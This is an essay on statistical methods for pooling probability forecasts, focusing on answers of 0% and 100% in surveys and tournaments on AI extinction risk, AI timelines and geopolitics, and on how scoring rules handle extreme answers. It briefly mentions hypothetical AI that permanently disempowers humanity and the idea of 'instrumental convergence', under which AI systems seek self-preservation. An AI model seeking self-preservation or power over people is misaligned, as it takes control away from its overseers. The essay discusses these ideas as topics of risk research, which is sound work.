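The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the easiest to test this on, because the Forecasting Research Institute's public data and code package, *xpt-lib*, includes the anonymous individual forecasts. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. From June to October 2022, they refined their forecasts in teams over four stages and could win prizes for good written arguments. Nobody could check forecasts about the years after 2030, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants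 would say, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute. The tournament defined "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither the superforecasters nor the specialists materially changed the other side's views in four months of discussion. The median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

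These medians depend on who is in the group. In the tournament, the median forecast of the 78 superforecasters who later completed a follow-up survey was 0.225%, about 40% lower than the median for all 88.

### Seven zeros among 163 answers

Vasco Grilo's reanalysis covers all 163 participants who answered the question about extinction caused by AI by 2100. Grilo deleted the seven answers of exactly 0% and converted each remaining answer into a yearly risk, assuming the risk is the same in each of the 78 years from 2023 to 2100. The last column below shows the results converted back into risk by 2100.

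| Summary of the 156 non-zero answers | Yearly risk | Equivalent risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.120% | 8.9% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Log-odds pool | 0.0055% | 0.43% |

The mean yearly risk is about 22 times the log-odds pool. Part of this gap comes from converting answers to yearly risks, which widens the ratio between high and low answers. The highest answer, 92%, is 92 times an answer of 1%, but its yearly equivalent is almost 250 times that of 1%. Averaging the original answers would give a somewhat smaller gap of at most 21-fold.

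If Grilo had kept the zeros, the choice of floor would not have mattered very much. Each tenfold cut in the floor multiplies the pooled odds by 10^(−z), where z is the share of zeros, here 4.3%. Lowering the floor from one in a thousand to one in a trillion takes nine tenfold cuts, which together would divide the pooled odds by about 2.4. The effect is similar for the other extinction questions Grilo examined.

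| Extinction by 2100 from | Answers of 0% | Mean yearly risk divided by log-odds pool, without zeros | Fall in pooled odds when the floor for zeros drops from one in a thousand to one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5 of 157 | 12-fold | 1.9-fold |
| AI | 7 of 163 | 22-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Nuclear war | 10 of 161 | 22-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Natural causes other than disease | 9 of 159 | 179-fold | 3.2-fold |

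For all four questions, the choice between pools matters far more than the number that replaces the zeros.

The last column slightly understates the effect of changing the floor because it leaves out the positive answers below 0.1%, which a floor of one in a thousand would also raise. Grilo's percentiles imply that at least eight of the positive answers on AI were around one in a million or lower. If we count those eight along with the zeros, the nine tenfold cuts to the floor would divide the pooled odds by at least 3.4 instead of 2.4. The true factor is higher if many people answered between one in a million and 0.1%, but it is probably still smaller than the effect of switching pools.

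A floor that seems cautious for one question can be far too high for another. The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. A floor of one in a thousand would change a superforecaster's answer of 0% to a thousand times that median.

The floor also matters more when a researcher reports superforecasters separately, because six of the 88 superforecasters (6.8%) answered 0%, compared with only one of the other 75 participants. Lowering the floor from one in a thousand to one in a trillion would divide the superforecasters' pooled odds by 4.1 and the other participants' by only 1.3, so the choice of floor alone would triple the apparent disagreement between the two groups.

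A later analysis of the same data charted the answers on a logarithmic scale, which cannot show zero, so it plotted each zero as one in a quadrillion. The analyst chose this number only to make the chart possible, and warned that the real beliefs might be much higher or lower. Using it as a floor would make the log-odds pool for AI extinction about 26% lower than using one in a trillion. The analysis also measured spread by the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which is sensible for these data. Fewer than 7% of the superforecasters' answers were zeros, so the 25th percentile is the same whatever number replaces them.

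### A chain of six steps

Alex Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* is a harder case, because it multiplies several probabilities. In 2022 Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He asked them to assume that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and to estimate how likely each of six steps towards catastrophe was, given that the earlier steps had happened.

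| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| AGI that does what people intend is much harder to build than attractive AGI that doesn't | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| The damage grows until AGI permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
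| This is an existential catastrophe for humans | 87.2% |
| All six steps, multiplied together | 18.7% |

Bates changed answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%, reasoning that people must have meant "almost completely certain". He left all other answers unchanged, so a stated 99.9% (odds of 999 to 1) counted as more certain than a stated 100% (changed to odds of 99 to 1). In a log-odds pool of 42 people, one person moving from 99.9% to 100% would have lowered the group's odds by about 5%. Bates admits that this is "slightly inelegant" but doesn't expect it to affect the main results much.

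Substitutions like these have a different effect on a chain of questions than on a single question. Someone who is certain of all six steps gets 0.99⁶, or 94%. Someone who rejects one step and is certain of the other five gets just below 1%. Rejecting two steps gives about one in 10,000, and rejecting all six gives one in a trillion. The lowest final answer a sceptic can get therefore depends on how many steps they reject, even though the form applies the same 1% minimum at every step.

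Zeros also affect a larger share of results when a forecast multiplies several steps together. Suppose that one of the 42 people answers 0% at each of six steps, and a computer model repeatedly picks one person's answer at random for each step and multiplies the six answers. Only 2.4% of the answers are zeros, but about 13% of the products include at least one. If the researcher averages the logarithms of the results, a tenfold cut in the floor multiplies the final figure by 0.72, compared with 0.95 for a question with only one step.

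The effect of the choice of average compounds in the same way. Suppose half of the respondents give every step 90%, the other half give every step 30%, and the model again mixes their answers at random. For one step, the arithmetic mean is 60% and the geometric mean is 52%. After six steps they are 4.7% and 2.0%, which differ by a factor of 2.4 even though no one gave an extreme answer.

Bates's model treats disagreement about each step as uncertainty about its true probability, and produces a distribution of possible risks. Averaging the log odds of that distribution gives the essay's headline figure, a 1.6% chance of catastrophe, while the plain mean is about 9.7%. The Future Fund, the charity whose contest Bates entered, had said that a figure as low as 3% would substantially change its plans, so the two averages fall on opposite sides of its threshold.

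The 1.6% and 9.7% figures use the same model and the same substitutions of 1% and 99%, so the sixfold gap between them comes from the averaging rule. A lower floor would widen the gap, because it would reduce the 1.6% and barely affect the 9.7%. But the floor would have to be much lower to have as large an effect as the averaging rule. In the example with one zero at each step, a researcher would have to lower the floor from 1% to about one in 30 million to cut the log-odds figure sixfold.

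Neither rule explains why 9.7% is only about half of the 18.7% in the table. When a model samples its inputs independently, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, so sampling the raw survey answers would have given a mean of about 18.7%. Some of the reduction must have come from the way Bates turned the answers into distributions. This reduction affects any comparison of the survey with the headline figure and is separate from the argument about averages.

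A reader of the essay accepted log-odds pooling for combining experts' forecasts, but argued that someone with a range of possible probabilities should bet using their plain mean. Suppose you win a game if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but you have no idea which. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. If you averaged the log odds instead, you would get 9% and refuse a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose, even though it gains you $5 on average.

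This seems right for a funder that has to act on one number. But the spread in Bates's model may not be like the uncertainty about the second coin, because it comes from disagreement among 42 people. Bates thinks that "means are misleading" here and that readers should look at the whole distribution, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

### Thousands of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each respondent saw one of three questions about whether AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

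| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The mean is two to three times the median in every row, so a newspaper could report either "one in 20" or "one in six" from the same 1,321 answers.

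The other summary statistics give some idea of how many researchers said 0%. In the version with a deadline, the middle half of the answers spanned 19.9 percentage points. People tend to give round numbers, so the range was most likely 0.1% to 20%, which would mean that about a quarter of respondents answered 0.1% or less. On a separate question about the long-run effects of AI, 64% gave non-zero probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so the other 36% gave 0% to at least one. This suggests that zeros on extinction were more common than in the tournament, though it doesn't count them directly.

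The published mean and median are not very sensitive to the number of 0% answers. If 15% of the 1,321 respondents answered 0%, deleting them would raise the mean from 16.2% to 19.1%. A log-odds pool would be much more sensitive, because with that share of zeros, each tenfold cut in the small value substituted for 0% would multiply the pooled odds by 0.71. High answers affect the mean more, and 13 people answering 100% would account for about one percentage point of it.

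Some extreme answers in the survey were probably mistakes. When Grace and colleagues asked how much AI progress the world would have lost if inputs such as funding or computing power had been halved, they got many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that people had misunderstood the question. For the timeline questions, they removed impossible answers from 196 participants, such as a higher probability for an earlier date than for a later one. This check targets confused answers, whether they come from sceptics or pessimists.

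### Timelines, where zeros are everywhere

The same survey asked half its respondents for the probability that AI could do all human jobs, or all human tasks, within a given number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the spread of the raw answers.

| Machines could do better and more cheaply | Within | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
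|---|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| All occupations | 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| All occupations | 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| All tasks | 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| All tasks | 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| All tasks | 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

At least half of the respondents gave a 0% chance that machines could do all occupations within 10 years. If nobody answered 100%, lowering the floor from one in a thousand to one in a trillion would divide the pooled odds by more than 30,000, compared with 2.4 for AI extinction in the tournament. Answers of 100% cause the same problem on other questions. For example, more than a quarter of respondents gave a 100% chance that AI could replace retail salespeople within 50 years.

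Grace and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using a linear pool. They fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, then average the heights of all the curves at each date. The drawback is that a minority of curves that stay close to zero can hold the average down for centuries. Adamczewski calculates that the average curve for all occupations doesn't reach 80% until 2843, although most of the individual curves are close to 100% by 2500.

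Respondents in the other half of the survey gave years instead of probabilities, and some wrote "never" or "infinity". Grace and colleagues entered 100 million years for these answers and found that the exact number made no difference. That makes sense for an average of probabilities, because an answer of 100 million years and an answer of a billion both imply about a 0% chance by 2100. But the number would matter a lot for an average of years. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of automating all occupations in 70 years, but the mean answer was 784,000 years. Three of the roughly 390 respondents would be enough to produce a mean that high, if each counted as 100 million years.

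Adamczewski tried to use the log-odds pool on these curves, but at nearly every date many of them were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and the pooled result immediately went to one extreme or the other. Rounding made this worse for answers near 100%, because ordinary software can store a number as small as 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1. Two people who are equally confident in opposite directions should cancel out, but the optimist's answer is rounded to 100% and forces the pooled result to 100%, while the sceptic's remains a very small number. Better code could fix the rounding, but it would not solve the problem for respondents who had typed 0% or 100% themselves.

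Log-odds pooling produces a usable curve if the answers are bounded first. Adamczewski tested several limits and found that the log-odds pool roughly matched the linear pool when probabilities below 10% were raised to 10% and those above 90% were lowered to 90%. This helps show how strongly a linear pool discounts confident forecasts. The limit looks very severe, given that one version of the survey asked people when they would be 10% and 90% confident. Adamczewski rejected bounded log odds for the headline result because the choice of limit is subjective and "massively affects the results".

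Adamczewski uses medians instead of means for the headline result, but has very low confidence that they are better. Medians have the practical advantage of giving the same curve whether the researcher takes the median probability at each date or the median date at each probability. Compared with the mean, the median gives lower probabilities for early dates and higher ones for late dates. After combining the questions about tasks and occupations, Adamczewski gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

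Respondents were more divided than those two dates suggest. For 2048, the middle half of their probabilities ran from 1% to 60%, and for 2103 from 25% to 100%. Adamczewski therefore recommends shading this range on the chart. This is perhaps the most useful suggestion for data with so many extreme answers, because it lets readers see the separate camps, which a single curve can't show. The wording of the question mattered at least as much as the averaging. In the original analysis, the 50% date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, even though the two milestones are nearly the same.

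### The expert panels of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey on AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, with a panel of 339 experts, and summarizes the answers in three ways, none of which requires a floor.

The default summary of the experts' forecasts is the median. For uncertain quantities, such as the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI, each expert gives 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates. For 2030, the median of the 50th percentile estimates was 18%, and the median of the 25th percentile estimates was 9%. Experts give values for fixed probabilities, so none of them has to enter a probability of 0%.

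For two questions with several possible outcomes, the panel's figures are averages, because medians might not add up to 100%. In one of these, experts predicted what share of panelists would describe AI progress by the end of 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. Their average predictions were 28% for "slow" and 23% for "rapid", which leaves 49% for "moderate". An expert who predicts 0% for one of the three lowers its average slightly and raises the sum of the other two averages by the same amount.

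The third summary is a linear pool of entire distributions. Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's three percentiles and mix the curves. Disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the overall spread, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other 49%. They caution that the mixture may be less reliable in its tails, since experts gave no percentiles below the 25th or above the 75th. The curves are unsuitable for estimating a one-in-a-thousand outcome, because the estimate would depend largely on the shape of the fitted curve.

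The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth round of a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who forecast AI's overall impact on society and the arrival of AGI, among other topics. For the first time, the panel was asked a question again from its first round, held in the summer of 2025. Medians and plain averages suit repeated questions because neither changes noticeably if one panelist moves from 0% to one in a million. If that panelist had given the only zero, the same change could raise a log-odds pool without a floor from 0% to several percent.

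## Whether very confident forecasters have been right

Every rule for handling answers of 0% depends on an assumption about how often events that people call impossible happen. If they almost never happen, a very low floor makes sense. If they happen one time in six, even a floor of 1% is too low. Nobody can check this rate for human extinction, but researchers have checked it for general knowledge, politics, war and a few milestones in AI.

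### People who were almost certain

The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes 1977 experiments by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein on how often people are right when they feel virtually certain. In one experiment, participants picked which of two causes of death killed more Americans and gave the odds that they were right. People who give odds of 100 to 1 should be wrong about 1% of the time, but these participants were wrong 27% of the time. Even at odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were wrong 10% to 15% of the time.

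Participants also meant the odds they gave. In a later version of the study, 13 of 19 agreed to bet money on the answers to which they had given odds of at least 50 to 1. Of those answers, 12% were wrong.

General-knowledge questions tend to produce more overconfidence than other kinds, so the overconfidence in these figures is probably near the high end of the range. Expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US National Weather Service forecasters show little or no overconfidence, but they regularly find out whether they were right. People who forecast AI extinction by 2100 get no such feedback, so the general-knowledge results may be more relevant to them than they first seem.

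### What experts called impossible

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts in fields such as political science and economics for his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins says typical questions had three possible outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's sequel with Dan Gardner, about 15% of the events that experts said had little or no chance of happening did happen, and about 27% of the events they called sure things did not.

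These answers were badly overconfident but still informative. If every question had three outcomes, an outcome picked at random would happen a third of the time, which is odds of 1 to 2. The outcomes that experts all but ruled out came true at odds of about 1 to 6. An expert's "no chance" therefore cut an outcome's odds to roughly a third, and a "sure thing" multiplied them by about five. If the same reduction applied to an AI catastrophe that everyone else put at 10%, one expert's 0% would justify lowering the figure to about 4%.

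That is only a rough guide, since "little or no chance" may include some answers of a few percent, and elections are quite different from extinction.

Tetlock also asked a few questions with much longer deadlines. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The scale went up in steps of 10%, and forecasters were told to round down to zero if they felt the probability was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all the answers were zeros, which can't be read as literal claims that the event was impossible.

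Over 25 years, the predicted change happened in 5 of the 42 nuclear cases (12%) and 9 of the 40 border cases (23%). The forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and on average underestimated border changes, though the underestimate was clear only for the first five years. Someone who answered 0% to every nuclear question at every deadline would have been right 116 times out of 126, with an average Brier score of about 0.08. Specialists in nuclear proliferation scored 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057, so both did better than this. The specialists outperformed the others mainly because they were good at distinguishing countries that would build weapons from those that wouldn't.

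On borders, however, specialists scored 0.097 and everyone else 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage. There were only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, so neither result is very secure. Together they suggest that a specialist's zero sometimes deserves more trust than a generalist's, but a researcher shouldn't assume so without seeing the specialists' track record on the subject.

### Half a million forecasts

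The Good Judgment Project, the research team that identified the first superforecasters, provides much more data. It competed in a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started in 2011. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. That is excellent calibration, especially as IARPA had tried to exclude easy questions.

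Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, but forecasts made with complete certainty, which were 7.8% of the total, came true only 84% of the time. These include answers of 0%, because a 0% on "yes" counts as a 100% on "no". Replacing every 100% with 99% would still have greatly overstated how likely these forecasts were to come true.

Very confident forecasts were least accurate early in a question's life, and these early forecasts accounted for much of the error. Moore and colleagues compare them to a baseball player swinging for a home run. Forecasters have better grounds for certainty when a question is about to close. If it asks whether a president will leave office by 31 March, a forecaster who answers 0% on 30 March has seen nearly all the relevant evidence.

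By this measure, the extinction forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were about as early as possible, made more than 75 years before the deadline.

In their supplement to the paper, Moore and colleagues separately examine answers of exactly 0% and 100% on 73 yes-or-no questions from the second year. These answers made up 9,008 of the 101,565 forecasts. Every question received at least one, and 61% of forecasters gave at least one. They accounted for 9% of the median superforecaster's answers, compared with 2% for the median forecaster outside that group. This is evidence against the idea that anyone who answers 0% isn't taking the question seriously.

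The supplement also reports that forecasters who gave only extreme answers on a question had an average Brier score of 0.33, against 0.38 in all other cases. Among people who forecast more than once on the question, the gap was wider, at 0.19 against 0.32. Extreme answers therefore contained real information and were better than the average forecast, though they were much less accurate than the forecasters believed. The comparison doesn't show that going to 0% improved anyone's forecast, because people probably chose the extremes on easier questions and closer to the deadline.

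Asking forecasters how expert they are doesn't seem to help identify which extreme answers to trust. Those who gave themselves the top rating for expertise were the most likely to answer 0% or 100%, yet self-rated expertise had no strong relationship with accuracy. An hour of training in probability helped more, cutting the average overconfidence of people working alone from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0 over the following year. Most people who answer surveys about AI risk have not had this training.

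### How fine a distinction can a forecaster make?

The case for the log-odds pool depends on forecasts of 0% being well calibrated and on small differences near the ends of the scale being informative. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes a test that used more than 750,000 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a coarser category and scored it again. If the original precision was only noise, rounding should not have made the scores worse.

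Rounding forecasts to seven equal categories, so that every answer from 0% to 14% became about 7%, made the superforecasters' average Brier score 10.4% worse. For untrained people working alone, the score got only 0.5% worse. Superforecasters' exact numbers therefore contained information that a coarse scale would lose, while most other people's contained very little. The result didn't depend on extreme forecasts, so it is evidence about precision across the whole scale.

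The finest scale in the test had 101 categories, one for each whole percentage, so the test can't show whether anyone can tell one in a thousand from one in a million. No realistic track record could. If forecasters call n independent events impossible and none of them happen, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Even if forecasters had answered 0% on all 344 questions in the tournament and none of the events had happened, this would have shown only that the true rate was below about 0.9%. Justifying a floor of one in a million this way would take about three million questions.

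### AI progress that forecasters thought unlikely

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known outcomes. Four of them were about how well AI systems would do on difficult tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports the average probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
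|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One surprise doesn't prove a forecaster wrong, since an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of error. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' numbers and about one in 500 by the experts', so the evidence would favour the experts by a factor of 65. But the outcomes were certainly not independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models led to all of them. If we count only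 the Olympiad, the factor is 3.7.

If a researcher starts by weighting both groups equally and then reweights them in proportion to the probability each gave to these outcomes, as a linear pool should in response to evidence, the experts would end up with between 79% and 98% of the weight. The superforecasters' median forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the experts' was 3%. The weighted average of the two would rise from 1.7% to between 2.4% and 3.0%, and it could not exceed 3% even if the superforecasters lost all their weight.

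That calculation assumes that people who misjudged AI's test scores are just as unreliable about extinction, and the tournament's data don't support the assumption. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the short-run questions with their forecasts of long-run risks and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. Across all the questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering within their own fields.

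A forecast of extinction combines a view about how capable AI will become with a view about what very capable AI would do. A sceptic in 2022 might have given a 50% chance that AI would far surpass people by 2100, and a 0.5% chance of extinction if it did, for an overall forecast of 0.25%. If events since then persuade them that such AI is certain to arrive, their forecast rises only to 0.5%, because a mathematics medal is not evidence about whether such AI would cause extinction.

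A sceptic who answers 0% because they believe machines will never be capable enough is in a much weaker position. AI has now done several things that most forecasters thought unlikely so soon, and sceptics of this kind should at least question what else they have ruled out. These results are strong evidence against dismissing AI progress, but they weaken the case for a 0% on extinction only to the extent that it depended on that dismissal.

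Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with postgraduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. Those who worried least about catastrophic risk were also the least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. This fits the suspicion that some answers of 0% come from people who haven't encountered the argument they are rejecting.

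This is weak evidence that they are wrong, though, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, so the worry may come before the knowledge. The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, and only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied. Field mentions that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. Both know the arguments well, but at least one of them is extremely overconfident.

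### What happened to the exact zeros

This evidence doesn't show how well people who answered exactly 0% did in the tournament, because the institute's summary gives averages for each group. On the Olympiad question, participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold, so no one had to give 2025 a probability of 0%.

Somebody could use the tournament's public data to check how well the seven people who gave AI extinction a 0% chance did on the AI questions. But seven people and four closely related outcomes are too few to distinguish insight from luck.

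The outcomes of extinction forecasts can't show whether people who answered 0% were right to be so confident. If humanity survives until 2100, answers of 0% and 3% will both look right, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. A forecast of 0% will look correct for as long as anyone can check it, so its record is no reason to trust it.

### Low forecasts that were right

Most things that sound unlikely don't happen, and the tournament provided examples of this as well as surprises. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change, or another that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about improbable events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat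 the prediction of no change. Someone who answered "0%" to every question about a dramatic event would have done well on most of them without knowing anything about the subject.

This is also why Tetlock's 15% doesn't carry over to extinction. The share of "impossible" events that happen depends on how often events of that kind happen. Careless forecasts of 0% are often wrong when one event in three happens, but they are hardly ever wrong when one in 10,000 does, and in that case a forecaster who says 5% every time is far too high.

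Forecasters can also be too confident about change. In the same tournament, they expected green technology to advance much faster than it did. The median expert thought that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster said 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram that year, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate on green technology. This looks more like a general tendency to expect more from technology than special insight into AI, although two subjects are too few to be sure.

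In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and far fewer did. Someone converting either prediction to a probability might well have written 100%. People remember these predictions because they were so wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often confident predictions of upheaval fail. But they show that an answer of 100% deserves as much suspicion as an answer of 0%.

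A better test would use near-term questions on which optimists and pessimists about AI expect different answers. In a project that Hadshar summarised, 22 participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The sceptics among them gave a 0.12% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the concerned experts gave 20%. The answers to such questions can show which side's view of AI predicts events better.

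### AI forecasters that avoid the extremes

AI systems now make forecasts too, and their builders have also had to deal with extreme answers. Many language models from 2023 were overconfident and forecast about as well as random guessing. Newer ones are far better, but they still sometimes misread a question, rely on an out-of-date article, or treat an open question as settled. These errors can produce a near-certain forecast that the evidence doesn't support.

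Many builders therefore cap their systems' forecasts with a floor and a ceiling. After a tournament for AI forecasters on Metaculus in the autumn of 2025, 39 builders answered a survey about their methods. Among the prize winners, 38% used a cap, including 47% of the top 15 and 29% of the bottom half. Capping had the strongest correlation with the winners' scores (0.48) of any practice in the survey.

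The difference between 47% and 29% is based on a few systems, and nobody assigned the caps at random. Builders who capped their forecasts may have been more careful about everything. Still, the finding fits the human data, in which going from 95% to 100% made forecasters less reliable. It also fits a simple calculation using the Brier score. Raising every 0% forecast to c improves the average score if more than c/2 of the events forecast at 0% happen. A minimum of 5% helps if more than 2.5% of them happen, and in the Good Judgment data, 16% of the forecasts made with complete certainty were wrong.

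The same calculation shows why the cap is unsuitable for forecasts of AI extinction. A 5% minimum would be an improvement only if events like this one, which forecasters put at 0%, happened more than one time in 40. It would also remove the disagreement the tournament was set up to study, because it would raise both the superforecasters' median and the experts' median to 5%.

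## Whether scoring rules discourage false certainty

A cap changes an extreme forecast after someone has made it. A tournament organiser can instead try to discourage false certainty through the rules for scoring and paying forecasters. This works better for elections than for human extinction, because nobody who correctly forecast extinction would be alive to be paid.

### The price of rounding down to zero

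Some scoring rules encourage false certainty. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a rule under which your score is the probability you gave to what happened, so higher is better. The chance of rolling a six with a fair die is about 17%. Someone who says 17% scores 0.72 on average, but someone who says 5% scores 0.80. Saying 0% gives the highest average score, 0.83.

A scoring rule is *proper* if you can't expect to do better by reporting anything other than your true credence. It is *strictly proper* if every other answer has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper. If your credence is p and you report q, your expected score (lower is better) is

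p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (p − q)².

Under the Brier score, reporting a probability of q when you believe p raises your expected penalty by (p − q)². Rounding p down to zero therefore adds p². If you believe the probability is 1%, that adds 0.0001, the same as saying 49% when you believe 50%.

The log score is also strictly proper, but its expected value is

−p × ln q − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q).

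When q is 0, −ln q is infinite, so the expected penalty is infinite for anyone whose credence is above zero. The table shows the expected penalty for various answers when the credence is 1%.

| Answer | Cost under the Brier score | Cost under the log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| One in a million | 0.0001 | 0.08 |
| One in a trillion | 0.0001 | 0.22 |
| 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |

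If an organiser pays $1,000 for a perfect Brier score of 0, nothing for a score of 1, and proportional amounts in between, a forecaster who rounds 1% down to 0% loses ten cents on average, which is probably too little for most people to spend even a minute thinking about the difference.

The log score strongly deters forecasters from answering exactly 0%, but deters them much less from answering one in a trillion. A forecaster who wants to say "basically impossible" can enter a very small number instead, and that number can still greatly lower a log-odds pool.

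*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) compares the Brier and log scores on a football match that Brazil wins. A forecaster who gave equal probabilities to a win, a draw and a loss gets a penalty of 0.33 under a halved version of the Brier score and 1.10 under the log score. A forecaster who was certain of a draw gets an infinite penalty under the log score, but a penalty of 1 under the halved Brier score, which is only three times the penalty for giving equal probabilities.

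Karger and colleagues recommend the log score for tournaments on existential risk because a forecaster who calls something impossible and turns out to be wrong can never recover under it, whereas under the Brier score they can recover by doing well on other questions. They think a scoring rule should not penalise underestimates of extinction risk more heavily than overestimates, even though underestimates could do more harm, because forecasters would then have a reason to exaggerate. Policymakers can decide how cautious to be once they have honest forecasts. This seems right, since a rule biased against underestimates would replace false zeros with inflated risks.

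### Limits that hide differences

An infinite penalty is a problem for a forecasting website because one typing mistake could permanently ruin a forecaster's record. Metaculus therefore accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. These limits mean that one of its scores, which gives 0 points for an answer of 50%, runs from −897 to +99.9. On questions about dates or quantities, Metaculus adds a small, uniform amount of probability to every forecast, so nobody can completely rule out any value within the question's range.

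SportsPredict's *scoring faq* describes a contest that uses the Brier score and accepts any forecast from 0 to 100. The contest can allow forecasts of exactly 0 or 100 because the worst possible Brier score is 1.

Because Metaculus accepts no answer below 0.1%, people whose credences are 0.1%, one in a million and exactly zero all do best by entering 0.1%. That minimum is a thousand times the superforecasters' median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2030.

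For someone pooling log odds, the website's limit works as a floor of 0.1%. A researcher who applies a floor to raw answers can try a different one later, but if the website applies the floor, nobody can tell which 0.1% answers were really zeros.

An organiser could accept every answer and cap the loss instead, but this makes the rule improper. Suppose the loss under the log score is capped at 6.9 points, the penalty for giving 0.1% to something that happens. An answer of 0% then loses no more than an answer of 0.1% if the event happens, and scores slightly better if it doesn't. Anyone whose credence is above zero but below about 0.27% gets a better expected score by answering 0% than by reporting that credence, so the cap would produce false zeros.

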